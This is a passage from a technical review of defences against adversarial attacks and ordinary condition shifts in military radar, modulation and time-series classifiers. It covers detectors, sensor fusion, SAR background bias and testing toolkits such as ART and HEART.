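| PGD | 0 dB | 68 |

More power made the single-step attack slightly easier to detect but PGD harder to detect. PGD can adjust the perturbation after each step, and more power seems to have made it easier to find perturbations that fooled both outputs. At 0 dB, 32% of the PGD attacks avoided detection and caused a wrong classification. For the other four systems in the comparison, including an adversarially trained transformer, the figure was close to 100%.

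Zhang and colleagues also report overall accuracy, but this figure combines results on equal numbers of clean and attacked signals. It therefore does not show the false-alarm rate, which matters most when attacks are rare.

For time series, *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) uses attack detection to choose a model. It first tests 14 network designs on several datasets under seven attacks and stores the results. When a new dataset arrives, the software checks for signs of an attack, identifies the broad type of attack, finds the most similar stored dataset, and selects the three designs that did best on it. It then trains these three on the new data and keeps the best.

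The detector compares the frequency content of each recording with that of clean training data. It runs one test with a Fourier transform, which describes the whole recording, and another with a wavelet transform, which also shows when each frequency occurs. It then uses the result from whichever test flags the larger share of recordings. If that share is below 13%, the detector classifies the dataset as clean. If it is above 87%, the dataset is classified as fully attacked, and anything in between as partly attacked.

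Kocal and colleagues used six public datasets of human movement, including one of the hand signals used to direct naval aircraft on deck. The software correctly labelled 40 of 42 fully attacked datasets and five of the six clean ones. The false alarm came from BasicMotions, where the Fourier test flagged every clean recording and missed every recording altered by five of the seven attacks. The wavelet test worked on the same data, but the software uses the higher of the two scores, so the wavelet test could not correct the false alarm.

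Both missed cases involved DeepFool, another attack that looks for a very small perturbation. On the naval hand signals, the tests flagged 15.6% of the attacked recordings and about 12% of the clean ones, so the detector could barely tell them apart.

The wavelet test also detected fewer attacks at a smaller perturbation budget. Averaged over the datasets, its detection rates for four gradient-based attacks were 90–93% at a budget of 0.1, but only 43–45% at 0.01. Smaller perturbations do less damage, so a complete comparison would count the attacks that both avoid detection and cause an error.

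Choosing a model by similarity cut total computing time by 78% compared with testing every design, and the attack success rate on fully attacked datasets was only 1.9 percentage points higher than with the best design. But attacks on the chosen designs still succeeded 43% of the time on one gesture dataset. The approach also gives results for whole datasets or large segments of them, so it suits a maintenance team that receives recordings in batches better than a radar operator who needs an answer about one echo.

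### Adapting after deployment

A modulation classifier may face unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar radio conditions at the same time. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) try to prepare a network to adjust to both from a few examples.

Before deployment, they use meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. Each task here consists of signals perturbed by one attack method applied to one substitute network. With network weights θ, each round first adapts the weights to a task using one part of its data:

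θ′ = θ − α ∇L₁(θ)

It then measures the loss L₂ of the adapted weights on the rest of the data and updates the starting weights to reduce that loss:

θ ← θ − β ∇L₂(θ′)

The factors α and β control the step sizes. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, which optimises the weights to work without adjustment on attacks already seen, this method optimises them to work well after a small adjustment.

After deployment, the classifier receives a few labelled signals and many unlabelled ones from the new environment. A second network learns to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a signal comes from the old environment or the new one. The classifier learns to recognise modulation types while producing features that make this prediction difficult. It should then rely on features that are useful in both environments.

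The team trained on RadioML 2016.10A and tested on RadioML 2018.01A, using seven modulation types that appear in both. The table shows the percentage of attacked test signals that the network misclassified. For the last two columns, the team used ten labelled signals per type.

| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Ordinary retraining | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
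| Clean signals | 79.6 | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Meta-learning | 53.6 | 45.2 | 39.1 |

Guessing among seven types would give an error of 85.7%, so the network trained only on clean signals did little better than chance. Meta-learning and adaptation each helped, and together they roughly halved its error, but the network still misclassified about two signals in five. The experiment also combined the attack with the change of dataset, so the table does not show how much of the remaining error came from each.

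The test attacks were only partly new. Owfi and colleagues paired five attack methods with eleven substitute networks. They trained on 50 of the 55 pairs and tested on the other five. Each method appears in eleven pairs and only five were held out, so training must have included every method. They computed the test perturbations on substitutes trained on the new dataset, never on the defended network itself.

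Adaptation takes under half a second with five labelled signals per type. As with the deletion method, the labels are hard to get. Owfi and colleagues expect them to come from pilot signals, which are known signals that a cooperating transmitter sends to help the receiver. For an opponent's radio, the 53.6% error without adaptation may therefore be more relevant. An opponent could also send misleading signals during adaptation, which this experiment did not test.

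### Combining sensors

The defences described so far all protect a network that depends on one sensor. Comparing sensors can detect an attack that completely fools one network, if another sensor gives reliable evidence that the network's result is wrong.

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested this on data from an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth, England. They combined a camera, a radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and size. A separate YOLOv8 detector processes each source. The radar and AIS detectors use recordings of the displays a crew would see, not raw echoes.

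The system then makes three checks. It looks for a matching detection from another source, compares the positions, and checks whether the size of the radar contact fits the size reported over AIS. Each check adds a fixed amount to the detector's confidence if the object passes, or subtracts it if the object fails:

C = C₀ + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃

Here C₀ is the original confidence, each δ is the size of an adjustment, and each s is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The system keeps the result between 0 and 1.

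The table gives the average confidence in detected objects, calculated from the errors the team reports. Confidence should be high for real objects and low for false ones.

| Test | Single detectors | With cross-checks | Best alternative defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects, no attack | 0.62 | 0.75 | – |
| False objects from an adversarial patch seen by the camera | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 (adversarial training) |
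| False objects from a perturbed display image | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.33 (JPEG compression) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | 0.00 | – |
| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 | – |
| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 | – |

Cross-checking sources worked perfectly when the attack affected only one of them, because no other source confirmed the false object. It helped much less with three or five false contacts, probably because false AIS and radar contacts could confirm each other. An average confidence of 0.69 is far above the detectors' default reporting threshold of 0.3. Against perturbed displays, compressing the image worked better than cross-checking, although Walter and colleagues warn that compression can also erase distant boats.

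The perfect scores require penalties severe enough to reduce every unconfirmed camera detection to zero, which might also suppress a real detection of a small wooden boat with no AIS and a weak radar echo. Confidence in real objects rose on average but varied more than before. In a military setting, a missing AIS signal would be poor evidence that a ship is false, because an opponent's warship can stop transmitting.

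Sensor fusion helps most when the sensors make errors independently. Suppose each of two sensors is wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ. The probability that both are wrong at once is

p² + ρ p(1 − p)

If each sensor is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong at once 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time, so the second sensor removes less than half of the errors.

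Sensors that rely on different physical effects often fail for different reasons. Fog, for example, obscures a camera's view but hardly affects many radars. Two networks that process the same radar image are much less independent, since a perturbation that causes errors in one often causes errors in the other. Errors can also become linked after the sensors have collected their data. In the maritime system, software combines the camera, radar and AIS displays into a single image before the three detectors process it, so an intruder who could edit that image would not need to attack each sensor separately.

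An opponent can also make errors coincide on purpose. A decoy that looks like a ship, returns a strong echo and broadcasts a matching identity would pass all three checks, although it would cost much more than a false AIS message. The value of p from a normal test is therefore a poor guide to the risk from deliberate deception. A better measure is how many separate things the opponent has to fake and how closely they have to match.

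### Attacks that allow for the defence

A high score against existing attacks may mean only that those attacks were not designed for the defended system. Suppose a denoiser D cleans the signal before a classifier f receives it. A fixed attack looks for a perturbation δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), the loss of the classifier alone. An adaptive attack maximises

L(f(D(x + δ)), y)

which is the loss of the complete system. If the defence includes a detector, the attacker also adds a term that rewards perturbations for avoiding an alarm.

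Testing a denoiser only against a fixed attack can make it look much better than it is. Suppose the loss changes linearly with the input and depends equally on many directions, and the denoiser removes nine-tenths of those directions. A fixed attack spreads its power over all of them, so it keeps only 10% of its effect. An adaptive attack with the same power puts all of it into the remaining tenth and keeps √0.1, or about 32%, which is more than three times as much. Real networks are not linear, so the gap may be larger or smaller.

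The studies in this section differ in how much of the defence the attack took into account.

| Defence | What the attack took into account |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training on spectrograms | The trained network |
| Cadence-velocity diagrams | The trained network, with an unclear budget |
| Denoising | No reported attack included the denoiser |
| Deleting harmful samples | Four standard attacks, not adapted to the deletion |
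| Indicator token | Both the classifier and the detector |
| ReLATE+ | The classifiers, but not the detector |
| Meta-learning and adaptation | Substitute networks only |
| Comparing maritime sensors | Individual detectors or sources, but not the combined score |

A white-box attack on an adversarially trained network is already adaptive, because the defence has no separate component to bypass. Czerkawski and colleagues therefore gave adversarial training a fair basic test, though PGD with more steps or several starting points might have lowered the scores. Among the defences that add a separate component, only the indicator token was tested against an attack designed to defeat that component.

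The denoising results contain a warning sign. With the start time at 0.85 and a budget of 0.1, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (46.7%) than under PGD (42.3%), even though AutoAttack combines four attacks and usually finds at least as many errors as PGD. This could happen if the attacks targeted the classifier alone, since the perturbation that best fools the classifier may not be the one that best survives denoising. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network that runs once per signal, so an attacker with access to it could compute gradients through it without special techniques.

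The test of the indicator token also leaves some doubt about how well it detects attacks. To make an attacked signal look clean, the attack should raise the detector's loss for the label "attacked". Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode does this for PGD, but their written description uses the label "clean", which would make the attack easier to detect. If the software followed the written description, the detection rate against a well-designed attack could be lower than 68%. The attack also gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and avoiding detection. A more thorough test would try several weights, because one aim may be much harder to achieve than the other.

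## Whether ordinary changes in conditions do more harm than attacks

A classifier that withstands an adaptive attack may still fail when a vehicle is parked on unfamiliar ground, even if nobody is trying to fool it. In one recent test, a SAR classifier scored 97% on familiar scenes but only 23% on new ones. Most studies of attacks cannot reveal this problem because they use MSTAR's standard test, in which conditions hardly differ from those in training.

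### The ground around MSTAR's vehicles

In MSTAR's standard test, the training and test images differ by only 2° in depression angle. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that both sets show the same vehicles with the same equipment in the same places. If the grass around one vehicle type reflects slightly more strongly than the grass around another, it does so in both sets, so a network that learns this difference will do better in the test as well as in training.

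Radar researchers have known about this for two decades. Shaya traces the warning to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter shared by the training and test images. In 2018, Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the absent vehicle over 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When Belloni and colleagues (2021) removed the clutter from images given to a trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Removing the vehicle instead lowered it to 27%. Accuracy fell to 50–60% when Geng and colleagues (2023) replaced the clutter in test images with other clutter.

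Training a network on clutter alone measures how much information the clutter contains, but a network that also receives the vehicle might ignore the clutter. Removing clutter from a trained network's input tests whether the network relies on it. However, a vehicle surrounded by blank pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and this may cause some of the errors. Swapping the clutter avoids the blank pixels, so Geng and colleagues' figure is probably the best estimate of how much accuracy a network trained on MSTAR would lose on unfamiliar grass.

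Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the clutter's contribution with Shapley values, the method that the modulation study used to find harmful samples. They divided each image into target (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C), and replaced some of these regions with random noise. If v(T, S) is the network's score for the correct vehicle type when only target and shadow remain, and v(∅) is its score when nothing remains, the clutter's contribution is

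φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C, T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C, S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C, T, S) − v(T, S)]

Each weight is an average over every order in which the three regions could be added. Across eight networks, the clutter contributed between 27% and 50% of the total. Its share was highest in ConvNeXt-Tiny, the largest network, where the vehicle contributed only 27%. These are shares of the network's score, so removing the clutter would not necessarily reduce accuracy by the same amount.

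One cause was the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to the clutter's, which differed between vehicle types in much the same way in training and test images. When Li and colleagues set this ratio at random between 11 and 14 dB, the networks relied less on the clutter. The larger ones still used its texture, so correcting the background's brightness is not enough to remove the bias.

### Blanking out the vehicle

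ATRNet-STAR is a newer dataset from China's National University of Defense Technology, intended to replace MSTAR. It contains airborne X-band and Ku-band images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Liu and colleagues reported 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this total includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The public release has 97,375 distinct images.

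Shaya tested whether the newer data had solved the background problem. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, which was trained first on photographs and then on radar images. One version received images with a blank square over the vehicle, and another received only the part of the image inside that square. Shaya masked training and test images in the same way, so the network had already seen blank areas in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

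| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle square only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

For the MSTAR result of 73.3%, Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128 by 128 image, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. Blanking out only the central 64 by 64 pixels gave an accuracy of 74.9%. At a depression angle of 15°, a vehicle 2.5 m high casts a shadow about 9 m (45 pixels) long, so the end of the shadow would lie outside the smaller square but inside the larger one. Enlarging the square lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, so the information must come mostly from the ground.

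The table also shows how a network can score 99% while relying partly on the background. Most of the test images can be identified from either the vehicle or the background alone, and every image in the standard test contains both. A network that relies on the vehicle can therefore score nearly the same as one that relies heavily on the background. The percentages overlap because many images can be identified either way, so 73.3% is not the share of the 99.1% that comes from the background.

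Another weakness of ATRNet-STAR's standard test is that it splits the images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies in both sets. This probably raises all three scores in the second row. The position of the blank square reveals little, since a network given only the square's outline scored 5.2%.

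The network trains on scenes of sandstone and bare soil. On held-out images from those scenes, the background alone was enough for 75.6% accuracy. When the network classifies vehicles in new scenes (a factory area, a city and woodland), the background lowers its accuracy, and showing it only the square containing the vehicle raises accuracy by eight percentage points.

But the background outside the square explains only a small part of the failure. Accuracy fell by 74 points between the familiar scenes and the new ones with whole images, and still fell by 64 points, from 94.7% to 30.8%, with only the vehicle square. The square measures 80 by 80 pixels, while a typical box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square is ground and shadow. In a cluttered scene, other objects may also hide part of the vehicle or reflect waves onto it. The experiment does not separate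 these causes, but masking the surroundings alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

Removing the background does not always improve accuracy in a standard test. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that the accuracy of two networks trained on MSTAR fell as more ground around the vehicle was included. Shaya's network did slightly better with the ground than without it. The choice of network and training may explain the difference, so a standard score is a poor measure of whether a method has removed the bias.

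Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that had learned general features from about 180,000 SAR images by filling in hidden parts of them. On whole images in the standard tests, it was about as accurate as ConvNeXt, which had started with photographs. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was four to six points more accurate, so it had learned to use the background better. Both networks were far too inaccurate to rely on in new scenes, where SARATR-X scored 16.8% and ConvNeXt 22.8%. In the official benchmark, SARATR-X did better than ConvNeXt on new scenes, at 19.5% to 16.5%, so the order depends on how a developer trains them.

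### New viewing angles

Shaya then trained networks on some depression angles and tested them on others, always using 230 images of each vehicle type. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks trained at one angle.

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | – | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | – | 41.6 |
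| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | – |

Accuracy was 83–89% at the angles used in training. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away. These averages include networks trained at several angles. Accuracy varied widely even for the same 15° change. It was about 71% for a change between 30° and 45°, but 42% for a change from 45° to 60°.

Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the strongest reflecting points change fastest at steep angles, but did not test this. Simple geometry supports this only for layover. An object of height h seen at a depression angle ψ casts a shadow of length h / tan ψ on flat ground, while layover moves the top of the object towards the radar by h · tan ψ.

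| Depression angle | Shadow length | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 3.7h | 0.3h |
| 30° | 1.7h | 0.6h |
| 45° | 1.0h | 1.0h |
| 60° | 0.6h | 1.7h |

Between 45° and 60°, the shadow changes less than in either of the other steps, while layover changes the most. Layover could therefore help explain why networks did so badly at 60°.

Training at more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. Tested at 45°, a network trained only at 30° scored 71.0%, while one trained on the same number of images, split between 15° and 30°, scored 63.9%. Shaya did not test adding images from a new angle to the existing ones, which is what a developer would normally do.

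### When some vehicles are missing from the library

Military recognition systems usually have gaps in their libraries of reference images. Shaya simulated this by giving the network images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of the other ten at only one, then testing whether it could recognise those ten at the missing angle. Shaya ran the test four times, with a different ten each time, to cover all 40 types.

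| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy when all types lack the test angle (%) | Accuracy on the ten when only they lack it (%) | Images of the ten labelled as one of the other 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 26.4 |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 68.7 |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 89.5 |

Adding images at the new angle to the library for most vehicle types made the network worse at recognising the types that still lacked them. Every training image at that angle showed one of the 30 complete types, so the network apparently learned to associate the angle itself with those types. In the last row, 98% of its errors were misidentifications as one of the 30, compared with about 77% if its errors were random.

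An operator would have little reason to suspect a problem. At the same angles, the network was 69–86% accurate on the complete types, and it labelled a missing vehicle as a known one instead of reporting it as unfamiliar. Shaya proposes comparing the radar's depression angle with the nearest library angle for each candidate vehicle, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This needs no change to the network, because the system already has the radar's position.

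### Offset vehicles and simulated training images

MSTAR's vehicles are also almost exactly centred in their images, and a detector in the field may not always centre them this precisely. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, reports that a network scored 93% on MSTAR but 41% on images with offset and rotated vehicles, and attributes the fall to those two changes. The experiment is preliminary and hard to interpret. Milligan calls the second dataset ATRNet-STAR, which contains only civilian vehicles, but the results list MSTAR's military vehicles, such as the T72. The second test also includes four vehicle types missing from the first, and Milligan did not test offset and rotation separately.

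Camus and colleagues provide clearer evidence about offset in a study of training on simulated images. An army rarely has enough radar images of an opponent's vehicles, so developers may have to simulate the images from three-dimensional computer models. Even an accurate simulation differs somewhat from a real recording, and *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* calls this difference the "synthetic/measurement gap". This gap also limits an attacker who has only simulated images, though networks trained on such images can still produce effective attacks.

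In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images, and the best methods recognised about 91% of the real ones. But SAMPLE's makers had already narrowed the gap between simulated and real images, so the result makes the problem look closer to solved than it is. They had modelled the same vehicles that the radar recorded, using photographs and notes from the original collection. They had also shifted each real image to line up with its simulated partner, which requires knowing what vehicle it shows.

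Camus and colleagues repeated the training with simulations that matched the real vehicles less closely. They downloaded vehicle models from the internet and used MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry. The simulated ZIL131 lorry was 40 cm too long, and some turrets and guns pointed the wrong way. The team tested the networks on real MSTAR images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three training methods. For the last column, the team also moved the simulated vehicles at random by up to five pixels during training.

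| Training method | SAMPLE | MOCEM, centred | MOCEM, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 23.5 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial training | 76.8 | 27.2 | 54.5 |
| Random noise, dropout and softened labels | 91.1 | 20.3 | 31.4 |

The method that did best on SAMPLE was the worst of the three on MOCEM. Shifting the vehicles by a few pixels roughly doubled the accuracy of the other two, so position affects accuracy. The MOCEM test also covers different vehicles and every azimuth, while SAMPLE covers only 10° to 80°, so the differences between the SAMPLE and MOCEM columns can't be attributed to poorer simulation alone. In a closer comparison, the team kept SAMPLE's simulated training images, undid the alignment of the real ones, and added other variants of two vehicles. The best method's accuracy fell from 91% to 48%.

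Nothing had gone visibly wrong during training, so a developer without real images would have had no warning.

Camus and colleagues then varied the simulated images much more widely, changing the resolution, clutter brightness and sensor noise at random and deleting some of the vehicle's bright points. This raised accuracy to 50.5%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 66.7%. They reached 75% by using a larger network and averaging over several models.

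Small changes to the vehicle also lower accuracy when the training images are real. The team trained a network on one of MSTAR's three T72 variants, which differ in equipment such as side skirts. The network recognised 93% of images of that variant but only 72% of images of the other two. For the BMP2, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%.

### Phase errors

A SAR computer has to calculate the distance between the radar and the ground to within a small fraction of a wavelength throughout the flight. *Sparse regularization with a non-convex penalty for SAR imaging and autofocusing* (2021) attributes errors to imprecise measurements of the flight path and to moving objects in the scene. *Knowledge-aided Two-dimensional Autofocus for Spotlight SAR Polar Format Imagery* (2015) lists turbulent air and approximations in the image-forming software as other causes.

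An error d in the assumed distance changes the phase by 4πd/λ. If this phase error is constant, it does not affect the brightness of the image. If it grows steadily during the flight, it moves the image without blurring it. A curved error causes blur, and vibration causes false copies of bright points. To see why, suppose the phase error is a · sin(2πνt), where a is small, ν is the rate of vibration and t is time. The radar signal is then multiplied by

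exp(j · a · sin(2πνt)) ≈ 1 + j · a · sin(2πνt)

The term 1 gives the correct image. The sine wave is the sum of two rotating signals of amplitude a/2, each of which produces a copy of the image shifted to one side. In the X band, a vibration of 1.2 mm gives a value of about 0.5 for a, so every bright point gets a false copy on each side with a quarter of its amplitude. The result resembles an attack that adds scatterers, but nobody chose their positions to fool the network.

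Autofocus software estimates phase errors from the radar data and removes much of their effect, but some may still reach the classifier. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020) found in *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR* that adversarial training recovered up to 40% in accuracy otherwise lost to vibration-like or random phase errors. It also raised accuracy by up to 10% under MSTAR's extended operating conditions, which are tests with larger changes than the standard one. More complex networks benefited more.

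The team also studied attacks, by altering finished MSTAR images and, for a set of simulated civilian vehicles, by altering the radar data before forming the images (Majumder, 2024, *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*). Altering the radar data is a more realistic test because the perturbation has to survive image formation, although the attacker would still need access to the data.

### Corrupted micro-Doppler recordings

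*Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how networks respond to nine kinds of ordinary data corruption, each at several levels of severity.

| Part of the spectrogram | Changes tested |
|---|---|
| Velocity | Stretching or squeezing the axis; shuffling neighbouring values; coarser resolution |
| Time | Faster or slower movement; lost frames; a different window length; hidden stretches |
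| Strength | Stronger background; added random noise |

Stretching the velocity axis roughly imitates a person moving in a different direction relative to the radar. The team also tried to keep the changes physically plausible, for example by limiting walkers to normal human speeds.

The researchers used recordings of six indoor activities, such as sitting down and falling, and recordings of people swimming, floating or struggling in water. They trained their main network, ResNet-18, in several ways. Photograph-style training varied the brightness and contrast of the spectrograms, cropped them and blurred them. Speech-style training, borrowed from work on audio, warped the time axis and hid bands of frequency or stretches of time.

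The team measured the damage by corruption error, which is the network's total errors across all severity levels, divided by those of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. A value of 0.7 means 30% fewer errors than the ResNet-18. The table gives the average corruption error over the nine changes.

| Training | Indoor: clean accuracy (%) | Indoor: corruption error | Water: clean accuracy (%) | Water: corruption error |
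|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 1.00 | 88.7 | 1.00 |
| PGD examples | 94.8 | 0.73 | 87.2 | 0.78 |
| Photograph-style | 96.9 | 0.80 | 87.5 | 0.99 |
| Speech-style | 95.8 | 0.70 | 90.9 | 0.73 |
| All three | 93.8 | 0.79 | 88.4 | 0.68 |

Adversarial training reduced the average corruption error by about a quarter but lowered clean accuracy by between one and two points. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining it with the other methods to balance accuracy and robustness. The combination worked for the water recordings, but for the indoor recordings, speech-style training alone gave better accuracy and robustness.

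Speech-style training had an advantage because its training examples included some of the changes used in the test. For instance, it reduced errors by 82% on water recordings with hidden stretches. Adversarial training used none of the nine changes, but it reduced errors for all nine in the water recordings and for eight indoors. This is good evidence that adversarial training can help with problems other than attacks.

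Accuracy on clean data was a poor guide to robustness. Adding an attention module, which gives more weight to selected parts of the input, raised accuracy on the water recordings to 90.9%, the same as with speech-style training. But the corruption error was 1.03 with the attention module, compared with 0.73 with speech-style training. Maps of what influenced the networks suggested that ResNet-18 relied too much on the background, with or without the attention module, much as SAR networks do on MSTAR.

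### Comparing an average with a worst case

Zhou and colleagues point out that tests of ordinary damage and tests of attacks measure different things. For a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y, a test of ordinary changes measures

average error = the mean, over a set of conditions c, of P(f(c(x)) ≠ y)

while a test of attacks measures

worst-case error = P(some δ within the budget gives f(x + δ) ≠ y)

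Tests of attacks and tests of ordinary changes in conditions cover different changes to the data. If they covered the same changes, the worst-case error under attack could never be smaller than the error under ordinary changes. Chen and colleagues' PGD attack lowered ResNet18's accuracy on MSTAR to 6.8%, below the 22.8% that Shaya measured on new scenes, but the attack could change each pixel by only one brightness step, while a new scene changes the whole image. These results don't show which problem will cause more errors in use, because that also depends on how often each occurs.

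Suppose a fifth of a system's images come from unfamiliar scenes, where accuracy is 70 points lower, and one image in a hundred carries an attack that lowers accuracy by 90 points. The unfamiliar scenes would lower average accuracy by 14 points, and the attacks would lower it by 0.9. However, an opponent would probably reserve attacks for the most valuable objects, so this average could understate the harm from attacks.

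An opponent can also choose the ordinary conditions. Parking a launcher in a factory yard or adding side skirts to a tank requires no access to the network and no computed perturbation. In Shaya's hardest library test, accuracy on the missing types ranged from 2.7%, almost the same as guessing, to 13.1%, depending on the training run and on which ten types were missing. Developers should therefore report accuracy under the worst ordinary condition as well as the average.

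Few studies test the same networks under both ordinary changes and attacks. In 2020, Inkawhich and colleagues covered phase errors, extended operating conditions and attacks on SAR classifiers. Czerkawski and colleagues tested the same micro-Doppler networks on late starts and PGD attacks. With spectrograms, training against one did not protect against the other. Zhou and colleagues and Camus and colleagues both found that adversarial training helped with ordinary changes, but neither group reported accuracy under attack.

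Changing the form of the input can also improve robustness to attacks while reducing robustness to ordinary damage. Cadence-velocity diagrams greatly improved accuracy under PGD attacks in Czerkawski and colleagues' tests, but they raised ResNet-18's average corruption error to 1.30 indoors and 1.71 in water. The networks and attack budgets differed, so these results do not directly contradict each other, but a developer should not assume that a defence against attacks also protects against ordinary damage.

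For SAR, the most useful missing test is whether adversarial training improves accuracy on new scenes. Chen and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks relied more on the target and less on the background, which might help when the ground changes. Researchers could check this with ATRNet-STAR's scene split by training the same network with and without adversarial examples, then measuring each version's accuracy on new scenes and against added scatterers.

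## Software tools, data sets and test programmes

A tester who wanted to run that comparison could download the images and ready-made code for adversarial training, but would have to find or write separate code for adding scatterers. Most people who test radar and time-series models have the same problem. There is plenty of free software for attacking and defending neural networks, and the US military has paid for much of it, but nearly all of its worked examples use photographs.

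### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The broadest of these tools is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that IBM started and a branch of the Linux Foundation now maintains. Its developers say it supports "all data types (images, tables, audio, video, etc.)". It includes more than fifty attacks, counting variants of the same attack separately, as well as adversarial training, input cleaning, attack detectors and randomised smoothing.

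The claim about data types is true in a limited sense, since attacks such as PGD also work on range profiles or engine readings. But none of ART's modules is specifically for radar or time series, and the closest are its attacks on speech recognition. Some attack names are misleading. The Over-the-Air Flickering Attack, for example, changes the colours of a video and does not involve radio.

ART also has modules that apply random changes while it computes an attack, so that the attack does not depend on exact conditions. They crop, rotate and blur images, add noise, and change brightness and contrast. A radio attack would need random delays, phase shifts and fading instead, and the tester has to write those.

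Example code for photographs usually limits every value to between 0 and 1, but I/Q samples can be negative, so the same setting would erase half of the signal's range. Complex numbers also cause difficulty, and the safest approach is to supply I and Q as two separate channels of real numbers.

Development of ART has slowed. Beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026), an automated assessment from May 2026, dates the last code change to November 2025. Its standard attacks still work, but a tester may have to keep older versions of other software to run them.

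### HEART, MAITE and the JATIC programme

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) funds HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit (ART). HEART contains a selection of ART's attacks and defences, with guides for military testers. Its developers describe it as "operation-ready and tailored for real-world DoD use cases".

The guides for HEART 0.7.0 cover only two tasks, image classification and object detection. The example notebooks use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and COCO (everyday photographs). The example closest to military use in the reference pages applies ten steps of PGD to overhead images from the xView dataset. The data-preparation functions all take images as input. SAR images and spectrograms would probably work too, since they are also grids of numbers, but the notebooks don't include any.

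HEART belongs to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO programme that gives military testers common tools. The tools exchange data through MAITE, a shared interface that defines the form a model, dataset or metric must take for the other software to use it. The current version, MAITE 0.10.5, appeared on 19 November 2026.

MAITE's documentation defines a single input for both image classification and object detection as an array with dimensions for channels, height and width. A third set of definitions, for tracking several objects, takes a video stream whose frames are pixels in the same arrangement. Version 0.9.2 also listed a "generic" set, which a developer could use to define an interface for signals. MAITE's stated aims mention sound and internet traffic among the kinds of data in the field, but MAITE has no ready-made definition for I/Q samples or sensor streams.

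A tester can work around this by declaring a recording of 2,048 I/Q samples to be an image with two channels, a height of 1 and a width of 2,048. MAITE's type definitions do not enforce the shape of an array, so the software should accept the recording. However, another tool could then treat the recording as a picture and resize it, which would change the sampling rate.

CDAO emphasised images deliberately. Its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) says that JATIC tests only models, starting with computer vision, because such tools work for many missions and later stages of testing require specialist knowledge of each mission. That is sensible for a shared toolkit, but testing radar models requires specialist knowledge from the start, because without it a tester cannot tell which changes to the data are plausible.

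Other JATIC tools deal with ordinary changes in conditions. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which simulates realistic damage to images, and DataEval, which looks for duplicates, misleading correlations and distribution shift in datasets. DataEval (2026), which reached version 1.1.0 in August, is also described as a computer vision tool. It looks for the kind of misleading correlation that MSTAR's backgrounds cause, but it would need suitable inputs, such as the brightness of the ground in each image.

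### GARD and the Armory test bed

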